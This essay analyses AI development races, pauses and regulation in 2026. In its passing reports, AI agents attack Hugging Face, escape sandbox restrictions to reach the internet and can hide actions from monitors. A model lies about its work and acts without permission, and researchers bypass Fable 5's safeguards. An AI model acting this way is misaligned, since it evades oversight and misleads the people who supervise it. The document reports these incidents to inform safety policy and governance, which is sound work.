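A race can also affect how long a company works on a model before releasing it. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), two firms improve their models over time, quickly at first and then more slowly. A better model does less harm, but the first firm to release gets more than half the market.

In Qi's main example, the first firm to release its model gets 70% of the market. A firm without competitors would release at time 2.40 (the units are arbitrary), when its model had reached 91% of its possible quality. The best release time for society is 2.64, at 93% quality. With two firms, the first release comes at 0.38, at only 32% quality. At that point, 70% of the market with a poor model is worth as much to a firm as 30% later with a good one, so neither firm is willing to let the other go first. Competition causes nearly all the haste in this example,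 since a monopolist that ignored the harm to society would still wait almost long enough.

Qi concludes that both firms release at 0.38, but the paper's formulas do not support this. If they split the market at that time, each would earn about 0.15, while a firm that waited until 2.40 and took 30% of the market would earn 0.21. The example therefore supports one premature release followed by a much better model. Qi also cites the four frontier models that different companies released within two weeks in November 2025 as evidence for simultaneous release, but the corrected model does not predict such a cluster. The preprint, which Qi labels preliminary, has not been peer reviewed.

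The more general finding, that a first-mover advantage makes the first release happen earlier, does not depend on this mistake. Adding firms has a similar effect, because the followers have to share what the first firm leaves.

### A large lead over a hostile rival

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft on races between states, find that whether a bigger margin is safer depends on the follower. Armstrong's formula, by contrast, implies that a bigger margin is always safer. In their model, a state can use a risky technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. A follower that is far behind gives up, because it could not win even by cutting corners. If the two states are only moderately hostile, a follower that is closer also waits. But a capable and very hostile follower may gamble on using the technology early, and in that case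 the danger falls if the follower catches up.

A policy that pushes a close rival somewhat further behind could therefore increase the risk. Export controls might make China's developers more reckless if those developers could then win only by skipping precautions. A much larger lead could remove that temptation. The model does not give the size of either lead in months, so it cannot settle whether the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would be enough.

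### A halt by the follower

A follower might also make the race safer by stopping first. If it is going to lose anyway, it is better off losing to a leader that has time for precautions. Once the follower has stopped, the leader can stop too without risking its lead.

Armstrong's model illustrates this. With *e* = 0.5 and a margin of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, and the follower expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the follower can give up its threat to overtake by binding itself to complete safety, the leader can also choose complete safety and still win, and the follower then expects 0.5. If *e* were 1, the follower would get nothing either way and would have no reason to stop.

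The argument needs several conditions to hold for the follower:

- It cannot catch up at current speeds, and it does not expect the leader to slow down enough to let it.
- It would rather see the leader win than see AI escape human control.
- The winner takes everything that matters, so a second-best system is worth little.

The leader also has to be able to detect whether the follower has started again, and to restart in time to stay ahead. The halt also has to pass without anyone finding a new method that would let the follower overtake the leader. However, the follower does not need to be sure that the leader will halt, because if the follower has truly lost already, even a small chance is worth taking.

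These conditions do not hold between the leading American companies, which overtake one another every few months. They come somewhat closer to holding between the United States and China, since Chinese models have stayed months behind. But China has good reason to keep competing even if it finishes second, because widespread use of slightly weaker models could still make it richer and more powerful. A secret restart would also be hard to detect, since developers can use their best models internally for months. If there were several followers, all of them would also have to stop.

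The models disagree about how well restraint works when only one of several equal competitors adopts it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals slow down when a firm credibly commits to more safety. In Gan's main example, one lab almost stops its capability research and the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of their compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, only about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. If the prize were smaller relative to what the labs would keep without winning it, rivals would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

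### What changes when the assumptions do

Most of these models leave out leakage, although followers in AI learn a great deal from leaders. Leaks reduce the leader's margin, which makes the leader less careful in Armstrong's model. They also reduce the reward for being first, which should make everyone more careful. In Gan's extreme case, all labs publish their findings immediately, so nobody can get ahead and the labs slow down as much as they would under a common rule. Real leaks are partial and delayed, so some competition remains. Qi finds that when a slower firm plans to give its model away, the leader releases earlier to earn what it can before that happens. It is therefore unclear whether leakage makes a race safer.

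People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the game is repeated, restraint is possible even without a government to enforce it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing is not in a country's own interest because it carries such large risks and makes opponents so much more likely to race.

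In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the size of the danger affects whether firms keep racing. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study, in which firms respond to the current state of the race. When it is high, racing forever is not an equilibrium. In between, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

Their formulas allow a rough calculation. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year when both firms develop at full speed, and safety knowledge advances at 40% of that speed. If both firms develop only as fast as safety knowledge advances, their profits grow by 4% a year without any risk. Developing at full speed then pays both firms better only if the hazard is below about 6% a year.

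However, greater danger does not always make firms more cautious. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race with a large prize for the winner and little for anyone else. In this model, a worse potential catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which firms deploy AI even though they expect a loss. This is probably because the catastrophe would harm winners and losers alike, so it gives no firm a reason to let another go first. Warnings about the danger may therefore slow companies only if they can see that their competitors will hold back too.

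Regulation can also change the results, but its effect depends on its design. In Qi's game, a minimum quality standard removes the reward for releasing a poor model early. A compulsory waiting period lowers quality if developers have to freeze the model while they wait, because they finish it sooner to keep their place. In the example, a wait of 0.19 would cut quality from 32% to 17%. The delay would help if developers could keep improving the model during it.

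Safety requirements lose part of their benefit if they don't also limit speed. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its compute, racing labs increase their research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety share. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord, which provides for controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, to reduce risk without slowing the race. Stafford and colleagues find that making a technology safer can increase the total danger by encouraging states to use more powerful versions.

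All this assumes that safety precautions slow developers down. If customers prefer careful developers, as Amodei believes, competition could encourage some precautions. That seems more plausible for precautions that improve reliability and privacy, which customers can notice, than for those that reduce the small chance of a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

Armstrong's model also assumes that the race ends once somebody wins, and counts only the danger from the winner's system. But AI systems can cause harm well before anyone wins, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Followers also build similarly capable systems after the leader does, perhaps within months. A large margin may still let the leader be careful with its own AI, but it protects everyone else only if the followers are careful too or the leader can stop them.

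## Can a leader slow down, and do others follow?

One strategy, known as spending a lead, is to get ahead and then use some of the lead time for safety work. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to get safety right. The strategy had its first serious test in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work on their most advanced models.

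### How much time a lead buys

Suppose a leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *v* of its usual speed, while the follower continues at full speed. The follower draws level after

*L* / (1 − *v*) months

A leader with a four-month lead loses it after four months if it stops completely, after eight if it continues at half speed, and after 16 if it continues at three-quarters speed. In each case, the leader has given up four months of progress, equal to its original lead, by the time the follower catches up.

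If the follower also slows down, to a fraction *w* of its usual speed, it needs *L* / (*w* − *v*) months to catch up. If the leader works at half speed and the follower at three-quarters, a four-month lead lasts 16 months, and the leader can postpone eight months of progress. How far a leader can slow down therefore depends on its rivals' response as well as the size of its lead. Some rivals may slow down without meaning to, because a leader that releases less gives them less to distil.

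Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of later models. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

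No company has a lead that long. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that American developers usually match each other within four months, and that Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. A company that slowed down alone could gain only a fraction of the time Amodei wants. If all the American companies slowed down together, they could gain a year at most, and only by giving up their whole lead over China.

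### Promises to slow down

In its Charter (2018), OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project was careful, shared OpenAI's values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI feared a late race without time for precautions, but it also wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence the technology's effects on society.

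This promise applied if OpenAI was behind, so it did not commit OpenAI to slowing down when it was ahead. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough to deserve help. It has never publicly invoked the clause. In a November 2026 essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI took a different approach, writing that AI developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" while working together on common standards.

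Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. In February 2026 it withdrew that promise and made pausing depend on having a significant lead, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts. Anthropic argued in the new policy that the world could end up "less safe" if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards.

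The argument is reasonable, since a pause by the most careful developer would leave less careful ones to set the pace. But it gives Anthropic the weakest duty to stop in a close race, which is when most models of competition predict the greatest danger. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as a significant lead. It had almost no lead over OpenAI in the public rankings of November 2026, so the delay it announced that month seems to have gone beyond what the policy required.

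Both companies have also said they would stop in some circumstances, whatever their rivals do. OpenAI promised in September to slow or stop work on any system that it could not "sufficiently safeguard". In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Neither company mentioned a lead in these promises, but each would again judge for itself when the condition had been met.

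### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Running a trained model is called inference. A company can stop any one of these activities and continue the others, so a "pause" can involve very different amounts of restraint.

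After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It soon resumed some of this work under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and four days later OpenAI announced that it would soon release Astra.

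OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. It did estimate that monitoring its models uses about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. On a fixed number of chips, that leaves about 83% of the earlier capacity for inference. If OpenAI's progress depended entirely on this kind of inference, the monitoring would use up a four-month lead in about two years. The real effect should be smaller, because the overhead does not apply to all of its research.

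The second pause began around 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models and resumed both 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In its November essay, the company wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but again gave no figure.

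OpenAI used the pause to attack its own defences. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much web software uses. OpenAI fixed the problems before resuming training. This is good evidence that even a short pause can be useful when a company has a specific job to do, though security holes are much easier to find and repair in 11 days than a model's bad intentions.

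OpenAI's competitors kept developing AI during its pauses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause and ten days after Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. Google does not seem to have announced a training pause, and by November it was close behind OpenAI on one public index.

OpenAI did not visibly fall behind, however. In November it was still level with Anthropic on Epoch AI's index. The two pauses totaled about 25 days, roughly a fifth of a typical four-month lead, and some work continued throughout. We cannot tell whether OpenAI would have been ahead without them.

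### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted better protection for the model's weights and more confidence in its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developer intends. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision.

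The delay applied only to pretraining. Meanwhile, according to Mathur, Anthropic began moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic continued sales and released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but it held some newer models back from general release until it had better filters against misuse.

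A six-week delay is over a third of a four-month lead, and between an eighth and a quarter of Amodei's estimate of the American lead over China. Amodei called the delay substantial for that reason. But the finished model could arrive less than six weeks late if Anthropic uses the time to improve its data and training methods. In its October share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

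Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. It accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something, because the prospectus also mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Still, outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the dates, and Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough to start pretraining.

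In an earlier case, it was easier to see what Anthropic had given up. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Customers could tell they did not have the model, but Anthropic could still use it in its own research, so the company gave up more in sales and publicity than in technical progress.

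### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

Anthropic also announced an experiment aimed directly at limiting recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

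The cost of waiting depends on how much the new model would have helped. If it makes research *g* times as fast as the previous model did, a developer that waits *T* days loses

*T* × (1 − 1/*g*) days

of research at the new speed.

| Research speed with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
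| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The doubling of Anthropic's pace that METR estimated took several models, so one new model probably adds much less. The 14-day wait may therefore delay Anthropic by only a few days each time. A wait would slow a developer more if AI became much better at AI research, which is when slowing down would be most useful.

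A wait also limits how often AI can improve itself. With a 90-day wait, a new model can help produce a better one at most about four times a year. OpenAI set records with new models in February, March and April 2026. If a 90-day wait had started at each release, OpenAI's researchers would still have been using a 2025 model in April.

The exemption for safety work is a weak point. A model that finds errors in training code makes the next model both safer and more capable, and Anthropic currently decides whether such work is exempt. Tech Trenches compares the rule to written instructions for a coding agent, which the agent can ignore unless the software stops it.

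### The Race to the Top

Amodei's broader answer to the problem of slowing down alone is what he calls the Race to the Top, in which a company shows that a careful practice is possible and competition then pushes other companies to adopt it. Rivals can also use the safety methods the company publishes, and its public analyses of risk help society supervise the whole industry. By this term, he does not mean a race to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

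Amodei gives recruitment as an example. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Nobody has measured whether a leader's greater influence over others makes up for this. Anthropic cannot compare the present industry with one in which it never existed, and he relies on his own judgement that the company's record "validates the overall strategy".

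Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt its safety practices. This might be a good exchange if those practices were good enough to make superintelligence safe, but Mowshowitz considers them "woefully inadequate". He therefore thinks the industry is getting more speed in return for too little safety.

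He also asks why Anthropic needs to be first, since Amodei says the method also works for a company that is behind. Anthropic could perhaps get much of the benefit from second place while accelerating the field less. A company far behind would attract fewer recruits and customers, but when leads last a few months, the company in second place is not far behind.

Mowshowitz also worries that the recruitment signal could mislead. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise its safety practices, even if something else drew them there. Other companies that tried to hire them may then overestimate how much recruits care about safety. He still thinks the effects are usually good. He is less generous than Amodei about Anthropic's record of sacrifice. In his view, the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice.

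### What rivals have copied

Published safety frameworks are probably the clearest case of a practice that spread. In September 2023, Anthropic issued its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar documents.

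Governments deserve part of the credit, because Britain had asked the leading companies to set out their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Anthropic wasn't the leader at the time, so this example supports Mowshowitz's view that a company can influence others without being in the lead.

Weaker commitments can spread in the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later Anthropic made its commitment to pause depend on its lead over other developers. There is no proof that Anthropic copied OpenAI, but both companies had made some of their caution depend on what their competitors did.

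The most recent example is the use of embedded evaluators, independent assessors with employee-like access to a company. Amodei committed Anthropic to the practice on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI soon did the same. The timing suggests that Anthropic influenced OpenAI, but OpenAI had its own reasons after the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier in 2026, it had let METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, examine its internal systems in a pilot review. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

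Companies have been much harder to persuade when acting would mean losing their position. The rival company heads who endorsed Amodei's call in September gave up nothing by doing so. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". OpenAI helped shape the wording.

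Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejected coordination, arguing that companies already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and eight other companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November, but Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. Neither the American nor the Chinese government joined, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

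OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay are not good evidence that one company's slowdown causes another's. OpenAI paused because its own systems had escaped their restrictions, and Anthropic set its own timetable. Anthropic announced its 14-day delay only at the end of November, so rivals have had little time to respond.

### Three plans for slowing down together

Since June, Anthropic has argued that a real slowdown needs several well-resourced developers in more than one country. Scientific American reported that the company cited Cold War arms-control agreements on missiles as a loose model and called for a credible way to check that everyone had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not consider this a genuine call to slow down. A company that will stop only if all its rivals do may never have to stop. Anthropic has since acted alone at least once,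 and both it and OpenAI have made more specific proposals.

Amodei's proposed law would go furthest. Companies would have to assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as public release. Evaluators would work inside each company to check what it does, as some supervisors do at banks. They could see whether a developer had used a new model for research during its 60 to 90 days. The United States could enforce the law against its own companies, but it would need an agreement with China to slow Chinese developers.

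OpenAI proposes capability thresholds instead of a fixed wait. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first, OpenAI would focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. It also wants limits, which would change over time, on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if nobody could understand it.

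Companies would need a common measure to agree that a model had reached a threshold. OpenAI suggests perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on to the *N* tokens that actually come next, then

perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*N*)

where *p*ₙ is the probability of the last token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4. At 50%, its perplexity is 2, so a lower score is better.

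OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and has published its own progress on the measure, despite the commercial sensitivity. But companies divide text into tokens differently, so they would have to agree on the same test passages and a common unit. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at difficult tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. And a threshold would give developers a reason to make their models look weaker than they are, so outside testers would have to run the models themselves. OpenAI's essay does not name anyone to run these tests or to stop a developer that crosses a threshold too soon.

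The two plans would affect a lead differently. If everyone has to wait 90 days, the leader stays ahead. If the leader has to stop at a threshold until it can prove its model is safe, followers can catch up to that threshold, and the leader may lose its whole lead. But nobody could legally overtake it without meeting the same standard.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body of their own, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in September that they hoped to launch it by early 2027. The idea predates Amodei's essay. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body in July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

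The model for SAFA is FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Federal law requires most brokers to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that SAFA would have no government oversight and that the companies have not set out its enforcement powers. The companies originally wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

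SAFA would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. Its founders have not decided whether it should test models itself, according to 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Some of those involved doubt that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has enough resources to do all the testing. None of the planned functions would limit how fast a company develops AI. Common tests could still reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious, because a company that spent a month on them would know that its main rivals had to do the same.

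### Do common rules protect the leaders?

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei has therefore asked for a narrow exemption so that companies can coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", meaning an effort to make it harder for newcomers to compete.

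Ferguson has a point, because a rule that slows everybody equally would keep the current leaders in front, and they can best afford evaluators, audits and secure computing clusters. Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would let frontier developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But a rule can benefit companies and still be necessary. If the danger is real, a small developer with a frontier model needs the same safeguards as a large one.

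The charge is weakest against the waiting period. If Congress applied the waiting period only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's rule does, it would slow the leaders without slowing most of their followers. A government regulator would also enforce it, so the companies could not change the terms for their own benefit. Amodei wants the law to be mainly a minimum that states can add stricter rules to, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of Anthropic's strategy, strongly agrees with him on both points.

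SAFA is much more open to the charge. Three of the strongest companies would help decide which models count as frontier and who may audit them. Meta and many open-weight developers would probably not face evaluation at first, according to 李, but SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that open-weight developers would struggle to help write those standards. Federal supervision and seats for outside developers would answer much of this criticism, but the companies' plan, as reported in September, includes no government oversight and leaves membership rules undecided.

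## Who decides whether a leader's model is released?

A standards body such as SAFA could set tests for new models, but someone would have to decide what happens to a model after testing. American developers mostly made this decision themselves in 2026, but in June the US government overruled Anthropic, and the company withdrew its most capable public model for 19 days.

### Four choices for a finished model

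| Choice | Who can use the model | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's staff and its own AI agents | Yes |
| Restricted release | Selected companies, researchers or government agencies | Yes, by ending their access |
| General release with safeguards | Any customer, within limits that the developer sets | Yes, but customers lose a tool they may depend on |
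| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware, with or without safeguards | No |

The developer can end the first three kinds of use because the weights stay on computers under its control. It cannot recall weights that it has published or that somebody has stolen. Even after the developer switches a model off, followers keep the answers they collected for distillation, attackers keep the vulnerabilities they found, and rivals still know what is possible.

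A company can offer one model in two forms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strict safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners. One of the main safeguards is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block dangerous requests and answers. Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic adds a safety margin by setting them to block many requests that are probably harmless. A user who gets slightly past them should then reach only that margin, not the most dangerous abilities.

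### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could have stopped before releasing each larger version, but it could not take back a version it had already published.

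OpenAI controlled access for only about six months. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own model of the same size, trained with roughly $50,000 of cloud computing. A frontier model now costs far too much for two graduates to copy, so a leader can withhold one for longer, but other large companies can still build their own.

### Three company decisions in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners through Project Glasswing. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes them as government and technology partners, including companies that maintain critical infrastructure. They could use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic restricted access because the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities, and no law required it to do so.

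It is hard to say when rivals caught up. In late June, US officials were worried enough about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to ask for a limited release, and on 1 September OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra in its highest category of cyber risk. These dates suggest Anthropic's partners had a head start of about three to five months, close to the usual lead between American companies. But officials might also worry about a model weaker than Mythos, and OpenAI did not base its category on a comparison with Anthropic's models.

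OpenAI applied its Preparedness Framework to Astra. Under the 2025 version, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI judged Astra to be its first model at this level and released it in tiers. The ordinary version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the full abilities. OpenAI planned to loosen the restrictions for more users through a programme called Daybreak.

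OpenAI's rival Anthropic may already have had a model with similar abilities. Mythos 5 had been available to some partners since the summer, and Anthropic claimed in June that the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other. OpenAI could limit the danger from its own model but could not decide who else had such abilities.

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own alignment tests. In a Wall Street Journal passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more often dishonest about what it had and hadn't done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

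The cancellation is weak evidence that a company would withhold a model its customers wanted. An assistant that lies about its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as a normal business decision. OpenAI kept the base model for further training and had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November. Customers already had a strong alternative in Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released a few days before the cancellation.

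### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to senior officials. Amazon had mixed interests, since it supplies Anthropic with compute and also builds its own AI models. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* suggests that other companies were also involved.

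On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The caller mentioned a national security threat but gave no details. Anthropic kept the models running until it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

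Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so the company cut off every customer, including Americans.

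### The government's explanation

Officials have given several explanations for the controls. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* summarises a Politico account that officials saw Amazon's findings as proof of a danger and were not persuaded by Amodei's arguments. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

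Officials may have had another motive. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos.

The fullest public account came from Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export-control agency BIS. A House committee questioned him in July (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk if the model spread. When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he answered that another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assesses models.

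The government has not published a technical assessment showing why the order was necessary. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own experts thought Fable 5 was well protected, although they may have reached this view only after the order.

### Is using a model an export?

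Lutnick relied on an unusual interpretation of export law. The law firm Steptoe explains that, under existing rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. If access to Fable 5 was an export, an American office could need a licence to let a Canadian employee use it.

BIS made the demand in an "is informed" letter, which it can use to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence, without first publishing a general rule. Kessler told the committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

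Lutnick cited two legal powers. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, identifies three novel features:

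- The department appeared to treat an AI model itself as controlled technology, whereas an earlier rule had covered only model weights.
- It treated remote use of the model as an export, although BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not one.
- It used a provision about particular countries' intelligence services to restrict every foreigner in the world.

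Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's probable defence, that access to a model might amount to a transfer of the technology because distillation is possible. But the rules on deemed exports exclude the form of a program that computers run, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. It would be odd to treat the possibility of copying a model more strictly than the possibility of reconstructing code.

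Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not clearly have it already. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew the order a week later but did not give up its claim to this power.

### What weaker models could do

Anthropic disputed the danger as well as the procedure. It gave the same task to less capable models, and several of them, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tested, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one demonstration of an exploit.

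Since Moonshot is a Chinese company, the order could not keep this ability from China, or from criminals, who could use the other models. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier releases.

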